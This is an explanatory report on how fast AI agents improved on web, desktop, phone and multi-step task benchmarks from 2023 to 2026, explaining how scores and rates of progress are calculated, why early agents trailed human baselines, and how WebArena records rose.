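# How fast AI agents improved on web, computer-use and multi-step task benchmarks, 2023 to 2026

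## What agent benchmarks measure and how a rate of progress is calculated

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. On its own, a language model takes in text (and, in many recent models, images), produces one text answer and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to an environment, such as a web browser or a desktop computer, where it observes what is there, acts, sees the result and continues until it stops or runs out of steps. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks in such an environment, with a check, usually automatic, of whether the agent finished each one. Since 2023 researchers have used these benchmarks to track how well agents handle websites, desktops, phones, command lines and multi-step office work. Scores have risen a great deal, but the measured rate of progress depends on what a score counts and on how the rate is calculated from two scores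 and their dates.

### One task from start to finish

For a benchmark of web tasks, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working copies of four kinds of website: a shop, a discussion forum like Reddit, a site for hosting code and the back office of an online store. Copies do not change overnight or block robots, so every agent meets the same pages. One task is to post a question on the forum about "whether I need a car in NYC". This amounts to filling in a short form, and a successful run goes roughly like this:

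1. The agent receives the instruction, behind a longer prompt that describes the browser, lists the permitted actions and gives a few rules.
2. It receives a first observation: the address of the page, the open tabs and the page's content. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues the content arrives as an accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on the page, in which each element has a number, a role (link, button, text box) and a label.
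3. The model writes out one action, for instance "click" and the number of the link to the New York forum. The software around the model passes the click to the browser.
4. The page changes and the agent receives a new tree, now with boxes for a title and a text. It types into them, one action at a time, and clicks the button that submits the post.
5. The model issues a "stop" action. If the task calls for an answer in words, the answer goes in with it.
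6. A script looks up the newest post on the site. The run passes if the post's address lies in the forum "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC".

The script in the last step does not check the route the agent took or what the agent says it did. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. For tasks that call for an answer in words, the script compares the answer with a reference. Some answers must match literally, but where people could phrase the answer in many ways, a second language model judges whether it means the same as the reference. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 such judgements by hand and agreed with 39. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such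 as finding a phone number that the shop does not list, and the agent passes by reporting that the task can't be done.

The agent chooses action *a*ₜ based on the instruction, the current observation *o*ₜ, and its earlier observations and actions. In response, the environment moves from state *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁ and returns a new observation *o*ₜ₊₁. When the run ends, a reward function gives it a score, in the simplest case 1 or 0. The state differs from the observation because the agent sees a page or a screen, while the reward function can read the database behind it.

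### The terms behind a score

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) defines a scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic around a model that allow it to carry out tasks. Other sources call it a harness or an agentic framework. Scaffolds may also keep a memory of earlier steps, make plans or retry failed actions. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), the dominant pattern is still a simple loop in which the model writes a line of reasoning, takes an action and reads the result. Because the model works through a scaffold, a benchmark score measures the two together.

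Grounding means turning an intention such as "press Save" into the right place on the screen. In the forum task, the accessibility tree makes this much easier because the model only has to pick a number from a list. An agent that works from screenshots has to give coordinates, such as 300 pixels across and 540 down, and a click that lands just outside the button fails. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop. They found that the agents' two main weaknesses were grounding and not knowing how the programs work.

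The step budget is the maximum number of actions an agent may take on one task. It was 30 in WebArena and 15 in OSWorld. The XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to OSWorld, tested agents with budgets of 150, 300 and 500. Its median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

A success rate is the percentage of tasks that an agent completes in full, while a partial score also gives credit for each checkpoint the agent meets along the way. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unfamiliar environments, gives each task a score between 0 and 1. It defines the partial score as the average of these scores times 100, and the success rate as the percentage of tasks that score exactly 1. If an agent meets nine of ten checkpoints on every task, its partial score is 90% and its success rate is zero. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the best agent completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial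 score of 54.8% in the same run. One agent's success rate therefore can't be meaningfully compared with another's partial score.

The human baseline is the success rate of the people who tried the same tasks in the benchmark's own study. Zhou and colleagues gave 170 of WebArena's 812 tasks to five graduate students in computer science, who completed 78.24%. Half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or from incomplete answers and actions. Xie and colleagues gave 100 WebArena tasks to their own group of computer science students, who completed 88%. The same group completed about 72% of the OSWorld tasks, using software they did not know. A human baseline therefore describes a small group of computer-literate students encountering the tasks for the first time, and someone who uses the software every day might do better.

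Scores also differ in who ran the test. According to the *OSWorld* website, the benchmark's maintainers list a score as verified only after they have run the agent's code themselves or, for institutions they trust, received the records of the run. All other scores are self-reported. This matters because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes documented cases in which models did worse in independent tests than in their developers' reports.

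### Three ways to state a rate

Calculating a rate of progress requires frontier scores, the best scores published by a given date, for at least two dates. In a hypothetical example, a benchmark opens with a best score of 10% and a better result appears every six months.

| Months since launch | Frontier score | Gain since the row above, in percentage points a year | The same gain, in log-odds a month |
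|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | | |
| 6 | 20% | 20 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 50% | 60 | 0.23 |
| 18 | 60% | 20 | 0.07 |
| 24 | 90% | 60 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 95% | 10 | 0.12 |

The simplest measure of progress is percentage points gained per year, and each point represents the same number of tasks. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must eventually slow as agents approach that limit. The last half-year in the table shows the smallest gain, 5 points, even though the agent's failure rate halved from 10% to 5%.

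Log-odds account for this by comparing successes with failures. The odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. When the success rate rises from 10% to 20%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4 and the log-odds from −2.20 to −1.39, a gain of about 0.81. A rise from 50% to 60% produces about half that gain (0.41), while a rise of only five points from 90% to 95% produces nearly as much (0.75). Dividing the gain by the number of months gives the rate in the last column, which is almost the same for the first and last half-years.

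Log-odds are used because they would track skill exactly if all tasks were equally hard and each unit of skill multiplied the odds of success by the same factor. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so log-odds track skill only roughly. They also have no finite value at 0% or 100%, and they change sharply close to those scores. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, going from 98 to 99 tasks passed adds 0.70. Faulty tasks distort the measure even more. If five of the 100 tasks have broken checks that no agent can pass, a rise from 85 to 90 tasks passed is a gain of 0.46 on the full set but 0.75 on the 95 sound tasks, so progress near the top looks slower than it was.

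The third measure is the time from launch to the human baseline or to saturation, the point at which the best scores are so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates systems. With a baseline of 78%, the invented benchmark passes it somewhere between month 18 and month 24, and a chronicler would write down 24. This is easy to grasp and needs no choice of scale, but it says nothing about the path in between. It also inherits every weakness of the baseline. An agent at 80% on WebArena has beaten the students in one study and is eight points behind those in the other. (Stanford HAI expresses each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline, which has the same trouble: 80% becomes 102% or 91%.)

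The starting point is also somewhat arbitrary, since designers tend to pick tasks that current models fail. Benchmarks that agents have not yet beaten give only a lower limit on the time needed to beat them, and averaging over only the beaten ones overstates how fast agents improved.

### Why scores do not simply join into one line

These rates assume that both scores come from the same test, but often they do not. In July 2025 the maintainers of OSWorld repaired tasks that users had reported as faulty, renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified and asked anyone using it to compare against the new results. They also let developers leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. An agent that completes 250 of the other tasks scores 67.8% if the eight count as failures and 69.3% if they are left out. The difference is small, but it is as large as some gaps between rival systems.

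Scores on smaller subsets of a benchmark are harder to interpret. *WebAgent-R1* (2025), a paper on training web agents by trial and reward, describes WebArena-Lite, which keeps 165 of WebArena's 812 tasks for testing and uses the other 647 for training. The score of a model that has practised on the test websites is not directly comparable with that of a model that has never seen them. Chance also affects scores more when there are fewer tasks. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the standard error (the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one) is about 1.8 percentage points on 812 tasks, 3.9 on 165, and 5.5 on 82, the number of OSWorld 2.0 tasks in the experiments of *RSIAgent*.

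A larger step budget can raise a score with no change in the model, because a task that needs 40 actions can't be completed in 15. Different tools can also raise a score, since one shell command can replace many clicks on some tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which presents a scaffold for long tasks, covers all 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, but its agent could also run shell commands, whereas the main official baselines typically rely on the graphical interface.

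Changing the scaffold can affect an agent's score as much as switching to a new model. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, completed 5.26% of tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also had the accessibility tree. In WebArena, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks when a sentence in the prompt told it to stop if it believed a task was impossible. Removing that sentence raised its success rate from 11.70% to 14.41%. Yet when Kapoor and colleagues looked at nine benchmarks and a list of current models in 2025, they found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of the models with the same scaffold.

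Scores can also differ in the number of attempts allowed and in how success is checked. An agent that succeeds three times in four will, if its attempts are independent, succeed at least once in three tries 98% of the time, but on all three only 42% of the time. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), on an agent for the question set GAIA, defines its main metric as the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts but reports the figure for a single attempt, which is the one to use in comparisons. *Surfer 2* (2025) includes a WebArena run with extra prompts for each category of task and a vote among five model judges, so even on the full 812 tasks its score comes from a somewhat different test.

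Better scaffolds count as progress when measuring what the best available agent could do at a given date, so only changes in the tasks, the budget or the check spoil that comparison. Measuring how much the models improved also requires a fixed scaffold, and few published series have one.

### The benchmarks

The table lists the main benchmarks by release year. The counts for AgentBench and WebArena come from Xie and colleagues. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) published all 466 GAIA questions but withheld the answers to 300.

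| Benchmark | Year opened | Environment | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | 2023 | Several separate settings, including a command line | 1,091 |
| WebArena | 2023 | Working copies of websites | 812 |
| GAIA | 2023 | Questions that need browsing, files and other tools | 466 |
| OSWorld | 2024 | Ubuntu desktop | 369 |
| AndroidWorld | 2024 | Apps on an Android phone | 116 |
| TheAgentCompany | 2024 | Simulated software company | 175 |
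| Vending-Bench | 2025 | Simulated vending-machine business | 1 long simulation |
| BrowseComp | 2025 | Hard-to-find facts on the open web | 1,266 |
| Terminal-Bench | 2025 | Command line | 89 (version 2.0) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 2026 | Desktop with self-hosted web services | 108 |

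## 2023 and 2024: the first scores, and why agents trailed question answering

Four early agent benchmarks included a human baseline, and agents scored far below it on all four. Zhou and colleagues published WebArena in July 2023, Mialon and colleagues published GAIA in November, and Xie and colleagues published OSWorld in April 2024. A month later, *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 116 tasks in Android phone apps. The best agent in each study ran on a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

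| Benchmark | Best agent in the first study | Agent | Human baseline | Gap in points | Agent as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-4, reading the accessibility tree | 14.41% | 78.24% | 64 | 18% |
| GAIA | GPT-4, with tools that a person chose | about 15% | 92% | 77 | 16% |
| OSWorld | GPT-4, reading the accessibility tree | 12.24% | 72.36% | 60 | 17% |
| AndroidWorld | GPT-4 Turbo, reading the accessibility tree | 30.6% | 80.0% | 49 | 38% |

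Some of these agent scores are generous. In 2023 a ChatGPT user had to pick GPT-4's add-on tools by hand, so Mialon and colleagues chose the tools they thought each question needed. AutoGPT, a scaffold that let GPT-4 pick its own tools, answered 14.4% of the easiest questions and 0.4% of the middle group, or about 5% of the whole set. GPT-4 without tools answered about 4%. The OSWorld and AndroidWorld figures also include some partial credit, since 12.24% of 369 tasks is 45.2 and 30.6% of 116 is 35.5, neither a whole number. The AndroidWorld figure comes from a single run. When Rawles and colleagues ran the same agent three times with different random names, dates and amounts in the tasks, it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%.

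### GPT-4 on single questions

GPT-4 was already close to experts on tests that a model can answer in one go. MMLU, which OpenAI used in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 got 86.4% of them right, according to figures that Mialon and colleagues cite, while experts score an estimated 89.8% and people without specialist knowledge 34.5%. GPT-4 therefore trailed experts by 3.4 points on MMLU, but ordinary computer users by 49 to 77 points on tasks it had to carry out. In log-odds, the gap was 0.33 on MMLU and between 2.2 (AndroidWorld) and 4.2 (GAIA) on the agent benchmarks.

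Guessing explains little of the gap between question-answering and agent scores. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%, while random clicking scores roughly nothing on agent tasks. But if GPT-4 guessed at random whenever it didn't know an answer, its score of 86.4% implies that it knew about 82% of the answers.

The choice of questions matters more. MMLU calls for specialist knowledge that most people lack, whereas Mialon and colleagues deliberately looked for questions that are simple, if tedious, for people but hard for models. The 77-point gap on those questions therefore overstates how far GPT-4 trailed people on everyday tasks. But the choice of questions can't explain the whole gap. Zhou and colleagues chose their types of website by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories, and GPT-4 still trailed the students by 64 points.

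Skill at answering single questions evidently did not predict skill as an agent. The best comparison for 2024 is between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model that spring. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on several common tests, including school mathematics and short programming problems. But on OSWorld it scored 2.42% from screenshots, against 5.26% for GPT-4V, and it trailed GPT-4V by 2.84 to 7.76 points in every setting where Xie and colleagues tested both.

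Scores drop in the same way within a single skill. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard tests whether a model can call the right software function with the right inputs. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, the leading models do fairly well when one call is enough, but much worse when they have to keep track of several turns or decide whether to call a function.

### Errors that multiply over steps

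The usual explanation for the gap is that the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows.

| Chance of getting each step right | Number of steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
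| 95% | 10 | 60% |
| 95% | 30 | 21% |
| 99% | 30 | 74% |
| 99% | 318 | 4% |

Agents on OSWorld 2.0 have had budgets of up to 500 steps, so a run of 318 is long but possible. The formula also shows how a model can do well on exam questions but badly on tasks. If GPT-4 had been as reliable at each step as it was on MMLU questions, it would have completed 23% of ten-step tasks. If a WebArena task took ten steps on average, GPT-4's 14.41% success rate would correspond to 82% reliability per step, and the students' 78.24% to 98%.

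GAIA allows a rough test of the formula, because Mialon and colleagues sorted its questions by the steps and tools that their annotators needed. Level 1 questions generally take at most 5 steps, Level 2 questions take roughly 5 to 10, and Level 3 questions can take any number. GPT-4 with hand-picked tools answered 30.3% of Level 1 questions, 9.7% of Level 2 and 0% of Level 3. If Level 2 questions take twice as many steps as Level 1 questions, the formula gives 0.303², or 9.2%, for Level 2, which is close to the actual 9.7%.

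The match is probably luck. The same calculation predicts 0.8% at Level 2 for GPT-4 without tools, which scored 2.6%, and 2.1% for AutoGPT, which scored 0.4%. The levels also reflect the number of steps only loosely, since one Level 1 question took its author eight. The human scores are more informative. Annotators answered 93.9% of Level 1 questions correctly, so the formula predicts 88.2% at Level 2, but they reached 91.8%. Human accuracy falls less with task length than the formula predicts, presumably because people notice and correct their mistakes.

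OSWorld fits the formula badly. Xie and colleagues grouped the tasks by how long people needed for them and tested GPT-4V with numbered boxes drawn on the screenshots:

| Time a person needs | Agent | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 16.78% | 84.91% |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 13.12% | 81.08% |
| Over 3 minutes | 4.59% | 49.57% |

If the number of steps grows in proportion to time, an agent that succeeds on 16.78% of short tasks should succeed on about 0.5% (16.78% cubed) of tasks that take three times as long. GPT-4V did better than that on the long tasks, partly because some tasks are impossible and the agent passes them by saying so. More surprisingly, it failed five in six of the tasks that a student completes within a minute. Errors compound as tasks get longer, but that doesn't explain why the error rate was so high on tasks this short.

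The formula works better for longer tasks in software and research. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, timed human experts on the same tasks it gave to models. Albayaydh and colleagues report that the leading models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take a skilled person less than about four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. With a constant failure rate, a 10% success rate on four-hour tasks implies a 96% success rate on four-minute tasks, so the formula fits both figures.

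### Dependent errors and recovery

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that an agent never recovers from one. The first benchmark papers reported success by task rather than by step, so they test these assumptions only indirectly.

The clearest evidence that an agent's errors are not independent from step to step comes from AndroidWorld, where the software fills each task with random details. Rawles and colleagues ran their best agent 20 times on each of a handful of tasks. When the details stayed the same in every run, the agent always failed to add or edit entries and rarely managed to delete them. When the details changed from run to run, it completed some of the same tasks fairly often, and the difference was statistically significant for two tasks, adding an expense and editing a note. The agent failed some versions of a task nearly every time, for instance because it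 had to scroll to find an element.

When errors cluster in this way, the formula gives too low a success rate. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of all tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average is 95% per step, but it completes 52% of 30-step tasks instead of the 21% the formula gives.

But an agent's error rate seems to rise during long runs, as its record of past steps grows. Albayaydh and colleagues describe web agents that completed 40 to 50% of tasks in short runs and fewer than 10% of the same tasks after a longer history of interaction, even though the model could still read the information it needed. They mostly failed by losing track of the original goal or getting stuck in loops. Software agents in long conversations similarly repeated failed calls and re-read files they had already processed.

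Agents complete many more long tasks if they can recover from errors. If an agent gets 95% of steps right and repairs half of its errors, its effective reliability is 97.5% per step, and it completes 47% of 30-step tasks. If it repairs four in five errors, it completes 74%. The early agents could recover in some settings. When GPT-4 had to find the colour of an object in the last scene of the film *Goldfinger*, its first search didn't give the answer, so it searched again for the colour of the parachute and answered correctly. A poor search query uses up one step and changes nothing on the page.

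Mistakes inside software were harder to undo. One GPT-4 agent in WebArena typed "DMV area" into a search box that already contained those words, and kept typing it until it ran out of steps. On OSWorld, a misplaced click often opened a pop-up or an unrelated program, and the agents couldn't get back. WebArena also limited recovery by stopping any run in which the agent made three invalid actions in a row or repeated an action more than three times on an unchanged page.

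Rawles and colleagues came closest to measuring how much it helps agents to recover from mistakes. Their scaffold, M3A, asks the model after every action to compare the screen before and after, say whether the action worked and suggest what to do next. With GPT-4 Turbo, M3A completed 30.6% of tasks, while a simpler version without this reflection completed 19.8%. The simpler version also lacked M3A's guidelines on how to operate a phone, so the gap can't be attributed to reflection alone. Results on TravelPlanner, where a model must write an itinerary that meets many constraints at once, suggest more clearly that models could fix many of their mistakes once something else had found them. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time. Albayaydh and colleagues recount that later reasoning models reached about 10%, and that adding outside programs to check the plan and report violations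 brought the best result to about 65%.

### Clicking and reading the screen

A more direct reason for the high error rate on short desktop tasks is that agents often clicked in the wrong place. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs by GPT-4V agents and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. Often the agent wrote a detailed and correct plan, but then repeatedly missed its target until it ran out of steps. Claude 3 Opus made related errors. It planned sensibly but mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C, or thought a double click would select a file rather than open it.

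This is the best count of failures in any of the first papers, but a run can go wrong in several ways, so the misplaced clicks found in 75% of failed runs did not necessarily cause 75% of the failures. Small changes to the screen also lowered the agent's success. It completed 50.79% of the tasks in a set of 28 where it did relatively well, but moving or shrinking the windows or covering the desktop with other programs cut that rate by 60 to 80%.

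Grounding can't explain the gap on other benchmarks, because several of the agents didn't have to locate elements in a screenshot. GPT-4 in WebArena chose elements by number and still completed only 14.41% of tasks. The best OSWorld score came from a text-only GPT-4 that read each element's position from the accessibility tree. On AndroidWorld, GPT-4 Turbo did better with the tree alone (30.6%) than with the tree and a marked-up screenshot (25.4%).

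Agents still had trouble understanding the screen in these cases. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that had to name the best-selling product of 2022 and took the answer from a list of recent best-sellers on the home page instead of generating a sales report for the year. Rawles and colleagues saw agents overlook visual cues, struggle with sliders and fail at tasks that only required confirming that the wifi was on. Neither study counted these errors by type.

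The accessibility tree's own drawback is its length. A single raw desktop tree runs to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). Even after Xie and colleagues filtered the trees, they needed 6,000 tokens to fit about 90% of single observations, and the agent also had to remember earlier observations.

### Little practice with software

Xie and colleagues suggest that the models had too few examples to learn from. The internet has a lot of text about software, but few records of someone using it click by click. When the agent was asked to reduce the brightness of a picture in the image editor GIMP, it couldn't find the right menu and tried menus at random until it ran out of steps.

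The scores by type of task fit this idea. The GPT-4 agent that led the OSWorld table completed 20.83% of operating-system tasks, many of which can be solved with a few typed commands, but only 3.58% of tasks in office programs. Written text contains commands in exactly the form an agent needs, but not actions such as dragging across spreadsheet cells. People completed between 70 and 75% of tasks in every category. The operating-system category is small, however. Its scores move in steps of 4.17 points, which implies 24 tasks, of which GPT-4 solved five.

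Zhou and colleagues make a related guess about training. Developers had fine-tuned GPT models on conversations, where the model responds to the immediate prompt and small differences in wording rarely matter. That would explain why the agents explored so little and overlooked details such as a box that was already full.

Both ideas are plausible, but neither team tested them. Testing them would require training a model on recordings of people using software and comparing it with an otherwise identical model. Agents may also have scored better with typed commands because a command doesn't require aiming a click.

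### Step budgets and giving up early

The early agents were allowed few steps. AndroidWorld typically allowed twice as many as a person needed, and OSWorld allowed 15, which Xie and colleagues judged to be enough for most tasks. It probably wasn't enough for all of them, since 30% of OSWorld tasks take a person more than three minutes. An agent also runs out of steps sooner if it needs several attempts to hit a button. But a larger budget only helps an agent that is making progress, and many of the agents were repeating the same actions.

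In WebArena, many runs ended long before the limit because the prompt told GPT-4 to stop when it believed a task was impossible, and it often did. Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without this instruction, and we can calculate the effect from the percentages they published. Those percentages also imply that 36 of the 812 tasks were truly impossible.

| | Impossible tasks passed (of 36) | Feasible tasks passed (of 776) | Total |
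|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence | 28 | 67 | 95 (11.70%) |
| Without the sentence | 16 | 101 | 117 (14.41%) |

GPT-4 had given up on about 426 feasible tasks, but without the sentence it completed only 34 more feasible tasks. Giving up was GPT-4's most visible failure, but it probably would have failed most of those tasks anyway.

Mialon and colleagues did not count GAIA failures by type, but their examples show that some failures had nothing to do with long tasks or tools. GPT-4 often failed at puzzles, many of which belong to the easiest level. One question about a missing piece of a Rubik's cube contained all the information needed, but GPT-4 reasoned incorrectly and gave the wrong two colours.

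### Strict checks

GAIA has the strictest check of the four benchmarks. A script compares the answer with the reference almost character by character, after minor clean-up. WebArena gives no partial credit either. If a task has five requirements and an agent meets each one 80% of the time, it meets all five only 33% of the time, by the same compounding formula that applies to steps.

But strict checks did not create the gap. Two of the four benchmarks already gave some partial credit, and agents still scored 12.24% and 30.6% on them. On GAIA, Mialon and colleagues found that models of GPT-4's level easily followed the required answer format. Human participants faced the same rules, so more lenient checks would have raised their scores too. In WebArena, for example, a student who gave a customer's name but left out the email address failed the task.

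### Faulty tasks and imperfect people

No agent can reach 100% on a benchmark with broken tasks, but the students' 78% score on WebArena doesn't show that many of its tasks are broken. In recordings of the students' failures, Zhou and colleagues saw misreadings, unfinished work and attempts that went further off course. The students may also have lacked knowledge that the tasks assumed, such as how to create a product in an online store's back office. *WebATLAS* (2025), a paper on a web agent that learns from experience, instead attributes the score to many tasks being impossible.

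Most of the gap would remain even if every task the students failed was broken, since GPT-4 would then have completed 18% of the sound ones. The last column of the table of first scores shows scores with this correction for all four benchmarks, and no agent exceeds 38%.

The teams put very different amounts of work into finding faults:

- Mialon and colleagues drafted 623 questions for GAIA and had two new annotators answer each one. They found 68% valid as written and corrected or removed the rest. At Level 3 only 47% were valid.
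- Xie and colleagues spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks of OSWorld, and expected that more checking would still turn up wrong verdicts.
- AndroidWorld generates its tasks at random, and it has no automatic procedure to confirm that every generated version is possible, according to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026).

GAIA's checking process also raised its human score, which was 92%. Mialon and colleagues counted a question as valid only if at least one of the two annotators gave the designer's answer, and they calculated the human score from valid questions alone. Questions that both annotators got wrong therefore could not lower it. People would score lower on the full set of drafted questions, though still far above GPT-4's 15%.

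When the human baseline is below 100%, an agent's score is closer to it than to a perfect score, so the imperfect baseline can't explain why agents trailed people. The baseline matters more when agents approach human scores of 72 or 78% and researchers have to decide whether the agent or the task caused the remaining failures.

### Which explanations survived

Later scores on the same benchmarks help separate the explanations. Albayaydh and colleagues report that a scaffold built for business use reached 61.7% on WebArena about eighteen months after the benchmark opened. Kapoor and colleagues measured 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions for Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. Strict checks, faulty tasks and imperfect baselines were there throughout, so they can't have been the main reason for early scores near 15%. Step budgets are harder to rule out, because developers often raised them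 when they built new scaffolds.

Poor grounding and unfamiliarity with software are now weaker explanations for why agents fail, at least on short tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues list short web navigation tasks and choosing a single tool among the areas of credible progress. On the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the best agent had a partial score of 54.8%. An agent that missed as often as GPT-4V did in 2024 could hardly have reached that score.

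The effect of length has held up best, although the length at which agents start to fail keeps growing. METR's figure of less than 10% success on tasks beyond four hours is already out of date. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the length of task that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completes half the time at 16 hours or more. Agents also remain weak at recovering from errors. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2026 study of ten leading agents in which neither more reasoning at each step nor more attempts at each task reliably improved results, partly because agents often could not tell which of several finished attempts had succeeded.

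## Tasks on websites, 2023 to 2026: WebArena and its successors

WebArena has one of the longest published score histories of any web benchmark. The best agent completed 14.41% of its tasks in July 2023 and about 73% in February 2026, which was still the highest score in October 2026. Most of the gain came before the spring of 2025. Developers reported much higher scores on benchmarks that use live websites, but some of the same agents scored half as much or less when other researchers judged them on new tasks.

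### The tasks and their checks

Zhou and colleagues wrote 241 task templates and filled in the blanks to get 812 tasks, about three per template. Some tasks span several sites. In one, the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums on a copy of Wikipedia, plan a route between them on a map and write the route into a file in a code repository. The students who provided the human baseline took 110 seconds per task on average.

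The script checked the forum post about needing a car in New York by inspecting the site after the run. For many questions, it compares the agent's answer with stored text. One task asks for the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number, and any answer containing both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" passes, even one that lists every customer in the shop. Another task asks for the name of the customer with the most cancelled orders, and the script accepts only "Samantha Jones", so it would reject a full sentence containing that name.

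Tasks from the same template usually follow a similar route, so teaching an agent one route can help it complete several tasks. In 2023, GPT-4 often failed to generalise in this way. GPT models had some success on 61 templates, but GPT-4 completed every version of the task for only four of them. For example, it could copy a single code repository, but copying all of an organisation's repositories takes many more steps.

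### The scores by date

Steel.dev, a company that provides browsers for AI agents, keeps a table of published WebArena scores. These are the main records, with the people who ran each test:

| Date | System | Model | Score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | First baseline agent | GPT-4 | 14.41% | The benchmark's designers |
| March 2024 | BrowserGym | GPT-4 | 23.5% | ServiceNow, its developer |
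| August 2024 | AWA-1.5 | Undisclosed | 57.1% | Jace AI, its developer |
| January 2025 | Operator | A model based on GPT-4o | 58.1% | OpenAI, its developer |
| February 2025 | CUGA | Undisclosed | 61.7% | IBM, its developer |
| September 2025 | DeepSky Agent | Undisclosed | 66.9% | Unclear |
| October 2025 | Claude Code with GBOX | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | GBOX AI, its developer |
| December 2025 | ColorBrowserAgent | GPT-5 | 71.2% | MadeAgents, its developer |
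| January 2026 | OpAgent | Gemini 3 Pro and a smaller model for clicking | 71.6% | CodeFuse AI, its developer |
| February 2026 | WebTactix | DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.2% | Its developers |

None of the scores after the first row is verified. Several developers published their code and run records, so outsiders can inspect them. The DeepSky score appears only in a public spreadsheet, with no paper or code. The WebTactix project reports 74.34%, but that excludes 13 tasks. Its agent completed 594 of the full 812 tasks, or 73.2%.

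The jump in August 2024 is also hard to check, because Jace AI's system is closed. Systems described in papers improved more gradually that year. According to an earlier edition of Steel.dev's table, WebPilot reached 37.2%, and Amazon's AgentOccam reached 45.7% in October. ScribeAgent, which combined GPT-4o with a model trained on records of people's work in web applications, reached 53.0% by December. Without Jace AI, the top score would not have reached 57% until OpenAI's Operator, about five months later, but the long-run rate would be the same.

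| Period | Months | Gain in points | Points a year | Log-odds a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to February 2025 | 19 | 47.3 | 29.9 | 0.12 |
| February 2025 to February 2026 | 12 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0.04 |
| Whole period | 31 | 58.7 | 22.7 | 0.09 |

Progress on WebArena slowed after CUGA on either scale, and the record did not change in the eight months after February 2026. Faulty tasks explain a little of the slowdown. If 10% of the tasks had checks that no agent could pass, the log-odds of success on the sound tasks would have risen by 0.13 a month before CUGA and 0.06 a month after it, which is still a drop of more than half.

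A more likely reason is that few people now run the strongest models on WebArena. The top four entries all use models from 2025, and the leader uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Several of the newer entries use much smaller models. WebChallenger scored 56.3% in June 2026, close to Operator's score in January 2025, with a 32-billion-parameter model and a smaller one for images. NVIDIA reported 50.86% in October 2026 for a model compressed to 24 gigabytes. The record is probably well below what the best models of late 2026 could score with a good scaffold.

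No agent in the table has reached the students' 78.24%. The record stands about five points short after 31 months.

### What the record-setting systems changed

Some early gains came from changing what the model reads and which actions it can choose, while keeping the same generation of model. AgentOccam shortened the descriptions of web pages and removed actions that the model seldom used well. It ran on GPT-4 Turbo, and a second call to the same model judged which action to take. Another 2024 system, a hybrid agent that could call a site's programming interface as well as click, reached 38.9%. A single call to the interface can replace a series of menus and forms, but only on sites that have such an interface.

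IBM's CUGA, short for Computer Using Generalist Agent, has the best-documented development. As Marreed, Oved and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent*, describe it, the team started with a simple loop of planning, acting and observing that completed 15% of a small sample of tasks. They then studied the failures and changed the agent in several rounds:

1. They split planning between two kinds of agent. A controller breaks the task into sub-tasks, keeps track of lists and loops and decides when the whole task is done. Other agents plan and carry out the individual steps of each sub-task. The team needed this mainly for tasks that copy data from one site to another or repeat an action over many items.
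2. They made clicking more reliable. The agent had often picked the right action but failed to find the button, or a pop-up covered it. The new version gets immediate feedback on each attempt, so it can try another way, and it sees a screenshot as well as the accessibility tree.
3. They moved the reading of information from a page into a separate agent, because a single prompt that covered both clicking and reading was too demanding.
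4. They added steps in which a model criticises the plan or the answer, to reduce invented facts and differences between runs.
5. They gave the planners knowledge of each site. A component explores a new application and builds something like a site map, and another rewrites unclear requests.

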